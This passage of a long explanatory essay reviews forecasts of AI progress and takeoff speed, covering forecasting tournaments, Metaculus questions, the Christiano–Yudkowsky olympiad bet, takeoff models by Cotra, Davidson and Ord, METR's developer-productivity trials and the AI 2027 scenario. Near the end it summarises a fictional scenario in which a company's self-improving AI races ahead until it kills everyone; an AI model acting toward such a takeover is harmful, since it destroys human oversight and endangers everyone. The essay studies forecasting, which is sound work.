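| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

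The superforecasters were more surprised than the experts by all four results. These misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because the results all depended on the same improvement in language models. Across the whole tournament, including questions on other subjects, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. The experts seem to have had an advantage on AI, but they too gave most of these outcomes much less than a 50% chance.

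Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to predict that year's progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the survey was meant to track a view in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, to reach 88% by the end of the year. It reached about 81%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. These respondents had chosen to take an AI forecasting survey and were looking only one year ahead, whereas the tournament participants had looked three years ahead, and several important advances came between the tournament and the survey.

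In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared a wider set of forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow, and that the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests it would have been reasonable to expect whatever a leader promised in six months to take between six and eighteen. He counts his own forecast from March 2025 among those that were too slow, which makes the comparison more credible. However, the comparison covers only one 18-month period of fast progress, and in a slower period the superforecasters might prove more accurate than the leaders.

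The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the panel's experts on 71% of its forecasts, and the median expert expected much less than the leaders of AI laboratories did. The experts' median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and the public's was 10%. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

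That judgement affects how to read the panel's later forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts' median date was 2050. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) summarises the survey's demanding definition of AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date than the experts here, 2047.

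Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that was 80%. Someone who held both median views would give AGI only about a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050. Quoting 2050 without the condition therefore overstates how likely the panel thought AGI was by then.

The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee objects that Benaich didn't define AGI, so nobody knows what would count as a hit. Benaich does grade his earlier predictions in public, and gave himself two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the previous year. He says that a prediction with several conditions should have to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" states no conditions to check.

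### Metaculus: a large jump and then a pause

Metaculus, a website where anybody can enter forecasts and change them at any time, uses unusually specific definitions. Its "weakly general AI" question requires a single system to perform well in a Turing test and on a school mathematics exam, resolve ambiguous pronouns, and learn an old video game. The question about the first general AI system has harder requirements, including a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, and assembling a model car with a robot.

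The median forecast for weakly general AI fell from about 2042 to about 2028 within a few weeks in spring 2022, when several laboratories announced unexpectedly versatile models. It fell further to about 2026 the following year. By 26 July 2026 it was August 2028, close to the 2022 figure, with about 1,800 people forecasting.

Forecasts for the harder question also moved much earlier. Sarma and colleagues describe a shift from about fifty years away to about five years from 2025, even for versions that involve robotics. In July 2026 the median was October 2032, somewhat later than that. So the crowd made most of its adjustment early and then stopped, while the surveyed researchers kept moving their date earlier. Neither event has happened yet, so these patterns don't show which group forecasts better.

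A precise definition makes a forecast easier to score, but it can also make the result depend on something few developers care about, such as a particular game. In the weak question, for example, models that do real research work have long been able to pass the exam parts of the test, but the question remains open until somebody demonstrates every part with one system.

### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

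A forecast date for AGI does not determine how fast takeoff will be. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without a complete four-year doubling before it.

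World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19%. If successive doublings took eight, four, two and one years, the economy would become sixteen times larger in fifteen years, and Christiano would call the takeoff slow.

Suppose that output grew by 3% a year for three years and doubled in the fourth. It would then be about 2.2 times larger, so it would have doubled within a four-year interval. But the takeoff would still count as fast, because the one-year doubling would begin before that interval was complete. The four-year interval must end before the one-year doubling begins, so that a sudden jump doesn't count as gradual growth.

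The word "slow" has misled many readers, because a slow takeoff in this sense can include an intelligence explosion. At 19% a year, the world economy would be growing far faster than it ever has, and in the example of doublings that take eight, four, two and one years, each takes half as long as the last. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether weaker AI would have very large effects on the world before the most powerful systems arrived. Christiano thought it would, because many people would be trying to make money from slightly worse versions of any important system.

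This definition improves on Bostrom's scheme of hours, months and decades because economists already publish the figures needed to apply it. But those figures would arrive late and could miss the event, since an AI could far surpass human researchers inside a laboratory while factories, regulation and construction held back the rest of the economy. By November 2026 growth in world output had not begun to approach either threshold, so the test could not show who was right.

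### The olympiad bet

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed takeoff speeds at length and looked for a nearer-term event they disagreed about. They had trouble finding one because Yudkowsky did not claim to know when jumps would occur, and Christiano expected trends to continue but wasn't sure which ones would matter.

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually each estimated the chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more, and Christiano at 8%. They bet only their reputations on the outcome. Christiano wrote up the terms in February 2022 and said that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%.

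The result in July 2025 favoured Yudkowsky. The table adds the tournament groups and gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | At least 16% | At most 0.71 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano, 2021 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |

All of them thought the event unlikely, and all would have scored better by giving it a 50% chance. Yudkowsky had given the outcome about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had thought the two men equally likely to have the better model of AI progress should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. That is a modest update, and it assumes that the two men's olympiad forecasts followed from their theories of takeoff, which is doubtful.

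The way AI reached gold also gives little support to a theory of sudden jumps. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold threshold. They needed up to three days on some problems, and people had to translate the questions into a formal language first. A year later, Deep Think read the problems in English and finished within the contest's time limit. This was fast progress, and Christiano was wrong about how soon it would happen, but a near miss followed by a success is roughly what one would expect from his view of takeoff.

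Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, as chosen by a rule he fixed in advance, though people rarely mention this forecast. Under his rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was the sixth, which neither the Google DeepMind system nor the OpenAI system solved. This forecast did well, but one unlikely event failing to happen is weak evidence.

Solving an olympiad problem also differs from doing research. Somebody has already shown that each problem has a solution, and contestants get four and a half hours for three of them. Researchers have to choose a problem, may need months of experiments, and often learn that their idea was bad. Rapid AI progress at the olympiad is some evidence about when AI systems might do AI research, but hardly any evidence about whether the first automated researchers would make the next ones arrive much faster.

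### What AI researchers expect from automated research

In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 people about AI self-improvement. Eleven were current or former researchers at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. In their 2026 paper, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, they report that 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

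Seventeen participants described a similar path. AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of research while people chose the direction, and finally run complete research cycles. Their predictions diverged after that. People at the companies took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did, and participants disagreed about when it might begin. One company researcher compared it to an event horizon because he could not see what something that improved itself so quickly would look like. Vinge set a similar limit on his forecast in 1993.

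The sample can't show how common these opinions are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of them because they had written about self-improvement or because other participants recommended them. People who find the subject silly probably declined. The definition was also ambiguous. It described each generation of AI building the next "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth. But exponential growth has a constant rate, and if each round comes faster than the last, growth is faster than exponential. Two participants could therefore agree that an intelligence explosion was likely while expecting quite different patterns of growth.

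In four interviews, participants proposed tracking AI's time horizon, from one or two hours of software work at the time to research projects of more than forty hours. By May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, at 50% success, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. The path participants described therefore looked plausible less than a year later.

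Seventeen participants also expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. They cited the value of keeping a lead over competitors and the limited supply of computing power. Others thought the need for revenue would force companies to release their models. If the most capable systems stay inside a few companies, outsiders will have to score claims about self-improvement using figures that the companies choose to publish.

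### Carlini's forecasting exercise

People interviewed about AI give their reasons but rarely their probabilities. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist known for his work on AI security, asked anyone willing for exact numbers. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) posed about thirty questions with outcomes in 2027 and 2030, including some on recursive self-improvement. Carlini complained that confident people tend to make claims nobody can refute, such as "AIs can never reason", and he wanted claims that could be proved wrong.

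Forecasters gave the probability of an event for about half the questions and, for the rest, a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini offered to email participants every January until 2030 to remind them what they had predicted, since people easily forget how surprising an advance once seemed.

In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) describes a problem he found before any of the questions came due. One question asked what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming competition. The forecasters gave ranges they claimed to be 90% sure of, but the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no outcome could fall inside more than half of them. For example, if half the forecasters say 40–60% and the other half say 80–95%, at least half must be wrong.

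Carlini saw the same pattern on every question, which makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. Both the people who expected AGI soon and those who thought language models would never be useful gave ranges that were too narrow. His respondents were readers of a specialist's website, and any of them could have entered 0–100% for the programming question. They were asked to limit their claims but didn't limit them enough. The exercise also shows that a judge can check forecasts long before the event by comparing the ranges with one another and working out the largest share that could be right.

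### Underrating benchmarks and underrating self-improvement

Superforecasters gave lower probabilities to AI's benchmark results than experts did and were also less worried about AI in the long run. In the 2022 tournament, their median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among the domain experts. Yudkowsky and Christiano fit the same pattern, since Yudkowsky expected a faster takeoff and also gave the olympiad result a higher chance. People who underestimate progress on benchmarks may therefore underestimate self-improvement too.

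Comparisons between individual participants in the tournament give this idea less support. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the questions that had come due and their views of long-run AI risk. A relationship would be likely if a general tendency to underrate AI explained both kinds of answer. The test is indirect, though, because someone can expect rapid self-improvement and little danger, or the reverse.

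The AI Impacts surveys suggest that researchers treat the two questions separately. Between 2016 and 2023 they moved their forecast date for HLMI 14 years earlier, while their ratings of the explosion argument hardly changed. There is good reason to separate the questions, because benchmark scores can rise faster than expected when companies spend more on chips, data and staff, whereas the acceleration of self-improvement depends on the returns to research. A forecaster who underestimated spending would have underestimated benchmark scores without necessarily being wrong about those returns.

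If scores rose faster than spending growth could explain, that would be better evidence that forecasters had also underrated the returns to research. Participants in these panels mostly forecast only the scores, so their misses can't be attributed to one cause or the other. A direct comparison would need the same people to forecast benchmark results, research spending and the pace of AI progress after automation. The pilot study on six years of progress happening in two comes closest to forecasting that pace, but its outcome is still unknown.

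## 2020–2026: models of faster research and the first tests of speed-up

From 2020 a small group of researchers, first at Open Philanthropy and later at the research organisation Forethought, tried to calculate how long a takeoff would last. Surveys and bets record only how likely people think one is. The researchers estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need, how much research AI could take over on the way there, and how much faster progress would then become. They assumed that AI makes research faster. In 2025 METR began to test a small part of that assumption by timing programmers with and without AI.

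### From the brain's computing power to the length of a takeoff

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report usually called "biological anchors". According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), she estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and predicted AGI on that basis. Moravec had also used the brain as a benchmark in 1988, but only to estimate the computing power needed to run such a system. Cotra also allowed for better algorithms. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed to reach a given performance is worth as much as twice the chips, so she combined the two into one quantity, effective compute. Her median date was 2050. Like Moravec's dates, it depends less on the exact estimate for the brain than on whether matching the brain's computing power is the right target.

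In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, from the estimate of about 2050 she had made two years earlier. One reason was that she had lowered her bar, because she thought AI that could automate AI research might transform the world before it could do most other jobs. Neither date has arrived, so her forecasts can't yet be judged.

Cotra's report was mainly about when transformative AI would arrive. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept her method for estimating the training requirement and added the feedback from AI to research. Davidson split the work into many tasks and assumed that AI needs more effective compute for some than for others. He measured takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of the tasks to when it could do all of them.

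His model advances in small time steps. At each step, spending, chip prices and the quality of algorithms determine the effective compute in the largest training run, and that determines which tasks AI can do. AI takes over those tasks, as far as available chips allow, and people move to the remaining ones. This speeds up research on both software and chips, so the next training run has more effective compute than it would otherwise have had, and AI can do more of the tasks.

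The length of the takeoff depends heavily on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks than to do the first 20%. If it needs 10,000 times as much, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years without feedback. If automation makes each tenfold increase take a quarter less time than the one before, the four increases take 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months, or about 33 months in total. With the same feedback, takeoff lasts 21 months if AI needs only 100 times as much effective compute.

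Davidson's median was about three years, a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's scheme. That is much faster than the general public probably imagines, but far slower than a takeoff in which an AI gains its advantage over a weekend. The size of the gap is largely a guess, because nobody has seen an AI that can do every task. The forecast is also hard to score, because no statistical office measures the share of tasks that AI *could* do, and people could disagree by years about when the takeoff began.

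Later modellers have tried to use fewer assumptions. In February 2026, Kwa built a model with eight parameters that predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. Having so few parameters makes it easier for critics to find the one responsible for the date.

### How much progress software alone could produce

In 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden, writing for Forethought, asked what would happen if AI took over all of AI research and the number of chips stayed the same. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

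Their answer depends on three quantities: how much research speeds up when it is first fully automated, how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. A large initial speed-up can compress several years of progress into a shorter time, even if returns diminish too fast for the loop to sustain itself. Like other forecasts of what follows full automation, this one has not yet been resolved.

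### How long one round takes

Most of these models treat improvement as continuous, although each round of the loop takes time. In an August 2026 paper for Forethought, Toby Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and works out how it limits growth.

Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation reached infinity because each round of improvement took half as long as the one before. Suppose instead that each round doubles AI's ability, and that rounds halve in length from twelve months until they reach three, the length of a training run. The first four rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 3 months, so after 24 months AI is sixteen times better. From then on it improves sixteenfold every year, which is extremely fast but is ordinary exponential growth.

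Making each round more productive doesn't remove this limit, because only finitely many rounds happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The doubling time can still fall towards zero. If rounds stay at three months but multiply ability by 2, then 4, then 16, the doubling time falls from three months to six weeks and then to about three weeks. Ord therefore thinks people should track the generation time separately from the doubling time, which mixes the length of a round with its result.

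The total time can be finite even if rounds don't keep halving in length. Ord credits Moravec with noticing that it is enough for the second generation of machines to be four times as fast as the first, the third nine times as fast, and so on. If the first round takes two years, all the later ones together take about 1.3 years. If the machines are instead twice as fast as the first generation, then three times, then four, the total grows without limit, so infinitely many rounds can never be completed in a finite time.

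Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. Some loops, such as designing a new way to manufacture chips, take decades. Improving pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) takes months. An AI could redesign its scaffold (the software that connects it to tools and keeps it on task) within seconds, but Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He thinks a plausible path has four phases: exponential growth at the speed of human research, acceleration while AI shortens the generations, exponential growth at a much higher rate, and a levelling-off.

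Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. For example, if a measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, the standard equation suggests that it will become infinite at a finite date. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure grows faster than any exponential and still stays finite on every date. Short-period measurements are still some evidence, and Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times.

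His argument is not very reassuring, because a constant tenfold speed-up would put a decade of progress into each year without any explosion in the mathematical sense. Even if a forecaster is right that growth won't become infinite, society might not be able to cope with it.

### Asking forecasters about a threefold acceleration

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about speed. One of the specialists had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a related field, and three more had done machine learning research.

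Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This test is demanding because growth compounds. If effective compute grew tenfold a year over those six years, it grew a millionfold in total. To match that in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

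The definition also had to cover models too different to compare on any one benchmark. METR and the institute asked forecasters to imagine a team with only the older algorithms and about three months to adapt them to more computing power. Effective compute is how many times more computing power that team would need to match the newer model. An imaginary panel of experts would judge whether the two models matched in economic value. This is clear enough for a forecast, but a real panel might struggle to agree. The forecasters' written reasons also suggest that some of them understood the terms differently.

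The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought the supply of chips was unlikely to accelerate sharply, and that improvements made after pretraining were the most likely part to speed up. The question is still open because the last two-year period that counts begins at the start of 2027. The two medians will have Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.006 if no acceleration occurs, and 0.64 and 0.85 if one does.

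The forecasters then gave new estimates, assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, the figure quoted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The specialists' median rose only from 20% to 20.5%. They may have already expected AI to succeed at such projects, or thought that success would still leave too much research undone. Good results on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, changed neither group's view much, because many participants already expected AI to pass human scores on it by 2027.

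A stronger assumption changed the specialists' forecasts more. They thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. The specialists' view is close to the 60% that Davidson and Houlden gave for a similar acceleration after full automation. Much of the apparent gap between 20% and 60% therefore exists because the 60% assumes full automation. Someone who accepts the 60%, gives full automation a one-in-three chance of arriving in time, and sees no other route to the acceleration should also forecast 20%.

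The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The specialists' medians were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. There were eighteen participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so another sample could easily have produced different medians. METR describes the results as only suggestive.

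### The 2025 developer trial

Nobody in the pilot had much evidence about how much AI was already speeding up skilled work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, July 2025) reports the best experiment on this, a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 programmers between February and June of that year.

The developers contributed regularly to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it contained 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took two hours on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

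When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool they liked or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available. METR measured how long the developers took to finish the work, including time spent on changes that other contributors asked for. Some earlier studies had instead counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, and AI can raise those numbers just by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. In METR's study, the developers defined each task before they knew whether AI would be allowed.

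Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result, gave them a detailed description of the trial, and paid more for better guesses. All the forecasts were wrong in direction as well as size:

| Source | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| The developers, before each task | 24% less |
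| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more |

The developers expected to work about 1.3 times as fast as normal and afterwards believed they had worked 1.25 times as fast, but they had worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. The 95% interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though the developers' own estimate lies well outside that range.

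The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they couldn't judge how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, which nobody experiences directly.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and so presumably used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and the projects were large and complicated. The tools were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their code suggestions. The tools also lacked the unwritten knowledge that regular contributors build up over years. Screen recordings show that developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more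 writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them.

The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount, and the others showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. This weakens the common objection that the developers were new to the tools. AI's high scores on coding benchmarks did not contradict the trial either, because those tests mostly check whether a program works, while a project's maintainers also care about documentation, style and thorough testing. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests in one popular benchmark.

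Becker and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen people working on unusually demanding code can't represent programmers in general. They thought AI might well help with new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon help in this setting too. The trial gives stronger evidence about forecasting. The 88 experts overestimated AI's practical value, while forecasters in the same period were badly underestimating its scores in mathematics. High benchmark scores therefore don't imply an equally large effect on people's work.

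### A follow-up with too few volunteers

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, and some of the projects were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

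Both intervals include no effect from AI. For the returning developers, the change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% time saving is probably too large to be due to chance alone. But six of the original sixteen did not return, and METR does not trust the numbers.

By late 2025 many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part in METR's study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

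Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine and a half hours each and the other two take two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps those two out of the study, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

The first trial weakens this argument because it showed that developers' expectations of AI could be wrong. If developers hold back tasks on which they wrongly expect a large gain, leaving those tasks out distorts the results little. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the follow-up data, suggests that by then the expectations had some basis. It estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted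 a substantial saving, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These gains are modest, and they come only from tasks that developers were willing to submit.

METR also had trouble measuring time, because some developers now did other things while an AI agent worked and found it hard to say how much time each task had taken. METR concluded, partly from conversations with developers, that AI was likely speeding them up more than in early 2025, but that the data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says more firmly that the data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". It also warns that the method has become unreliable, but quoting only its headline finding leaves out most of METR's original caution.

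The lack of volunteers is some evidence that AI had become useful, since people turned down paid work rather than do without it. But it may partly reflect that AI makes work more pleasant. Several developers in the first trial said that using AI took less effort, even though they had been slower with it.

METR has since considered shorter and better-paid experiments, standardized tasks, and trials in which each person works entirely with or entirely without AI. In a pilot listed on 30 November 2026 in METR's *研究笔记*, the Chinese edition of its research notes, participants had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Such a trial should be easier to recruit for because nobody has to give up AI. It can measure how much better one model is than another, but not how much either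 helps compared with working without AI.

### What people say about their own speed-up

Surveys cost less than trials and can easily recruit people who use AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, because people also use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive chart.

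In retrospect, the median respondent estimated the gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times. Developers in METR's first trial, working at about the same time, believed they were 1.25 times as fast, but measurements showed they were slower. The respondents were different people doing different work, so their estimate may have been right, but the similarity is a good reason not to treat it as confirmed just because it is plausible and widely shared. The respondents also forecast a gain of 2.5 times for March 2027. Asking them again is the obvious way to check that forecast, but it would only show whether their answers are consistent.

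METR examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It found public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Two others described abilities that METR doubted current AI had. One seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, though it was more impressive in quantity than in value. The last two gave too little detail to judge.

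METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more realistic or too pessimistic. A more basic weakness is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. Respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, which is consistent with a large benefit. METR gives this little weight because an AI model estimated the salaries and the answers varied wildly.

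The reported gains may still be real. A threefold speed-up was much more believable in 2026 than a year earlier, when the tools were worse. But the trial shows that sincere, experienced people can be wrong by 39 percentage points about AI's effect on their own work, and no equally good experiment has tested whether their estimates later became more accurate.

### From one programmer to a laboratory

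METR's trials measured how much AI tools changed individual developers' speed on programming tasks, not whether any laboratory's models improved faster. The participants were maintaining ordinary software, mostly in tasks that took a few hours. They weren't choosing research questions or waiting for experiments to finish. A laboratory can also run AI agents on its own projects overnight without anyone working alongside them, and a measure of individual speed-up does not capture that work.

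Kwa estimates a whole laboratory's speed-up from that of its researchers, using a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The rule multiplies the labour speed-up, raised to the power of 0.55, by the growth in computing power, raised to the power of 0.45. If researchers work three times as fast, as the survey respondents say, the laboratory's research goes about 1.8 times as fast. If the 18% time saving from the follow-up trial is closer to the truth, it goes only about 1.1 times as fast. To double the pace through labour alone, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.

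Under the same rule, tripling a laboratory's computing power makes its research about 1.6 times as fast, even if AI gives the staff no help. Faster progress at a laboratory is therefore poor evidence that AI has made its staff faster. The slowdown among 16 programmers was likewise poor evidence against faster progress at a laboratory.

The first trial also helps interpret how much code companies produce. Developers who completed tasks under both conditions added more lines of code when they were allowed to use AI, and Kwa's central estimate is 1.83 times as many. If AI lengthened the code of Anthropic's staff to the same degree, correcting for this would reduce their eightfold increase in code to about 4.4 times. In Kwa's more cautious model, where AI helps less with important code than with unimportant code, the gain per researcher would then be roughly twofold. He has little confidence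 in the correction because the plausible range for the 1.83 estimate is 1.22 to 2.57 and newer models may write differently.

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to connect such figures to the takeoff models. They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate that each extra point must raise research productivity by about 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. From the gains reported for AI engineers, they estimate that the real effect since the arrival of coding agents has been about 9% per point, which was not yet enough to sustain that acceleration.

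That estimate is very sensitive to errors in engineers' reports. If the effect compounds, 9% a point multiplies productivity by 2.4 over ten points, while 15% multiplies it by 4. If the true multiplier were half what the engineers reported, the effect would be less than 2% a point, far below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and see signs that the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

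## 2025–2026: the AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

In April 2025 a takeoff model reached a much wider public than its predecessors because its makers published it with a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and Eli Lifland worked on the numerical forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which produced the story, has since moved its forecast dates later and then earlier again.

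### From automated coding to superintelligence

In the story, the AI agents of 2025 are unreliable personal assistants, but more specialised agents are already changing how programmers work. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, to stay ahead of its American and Chinese rivals. During 2026, AI takes over much of OpenBrain's coding. A "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down, and in the other it keeps racing until AI kills everyone.

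Takeoff in AI 2027 is fast because the self-improvement happens in software, with OpenBrain's AI mostly improving AI research itself. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander describes the sceptics' alternative, in which takeoff lasts decades because AI has to automate more of the economy, including chip factories, before it can get much smarter.

The simpler version of the forecasting model extends the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder would be as productive as a laboratory that had made all its programmers as good as its best one, sped each of them up thirtyfold, and hired thirty copies of each. The model also accounts for AI speeding up research before that point, which brings the date forward. A different version starts from AI's scores on research tasks and adds time for the gap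 between benchmarks and real work.

For milestones after the superhuman coder, the forecasters used a different method. They estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each one without AI, and how many times faster AI would make the research. If people would need five years and AI makes research ten times as fast, the step takes six months. The multiplier grows with each step, so later steps go faster. The forecasters' median settings produced an intelligence explosion, with each doubling of research speed taking about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

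### The most likely year and the median

Kokotajlo and his colleagues set the story in 2027 because they thought AGI was more likely to arrive that year than in any other. Their medians, the years by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

The most likely year for AGI and the median year can differ because the possible dates stretch much further into the future than into the past. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, 12% in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 38% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%. This person also gives an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

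Other people connected with the project expected progress to take longer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters predicted.

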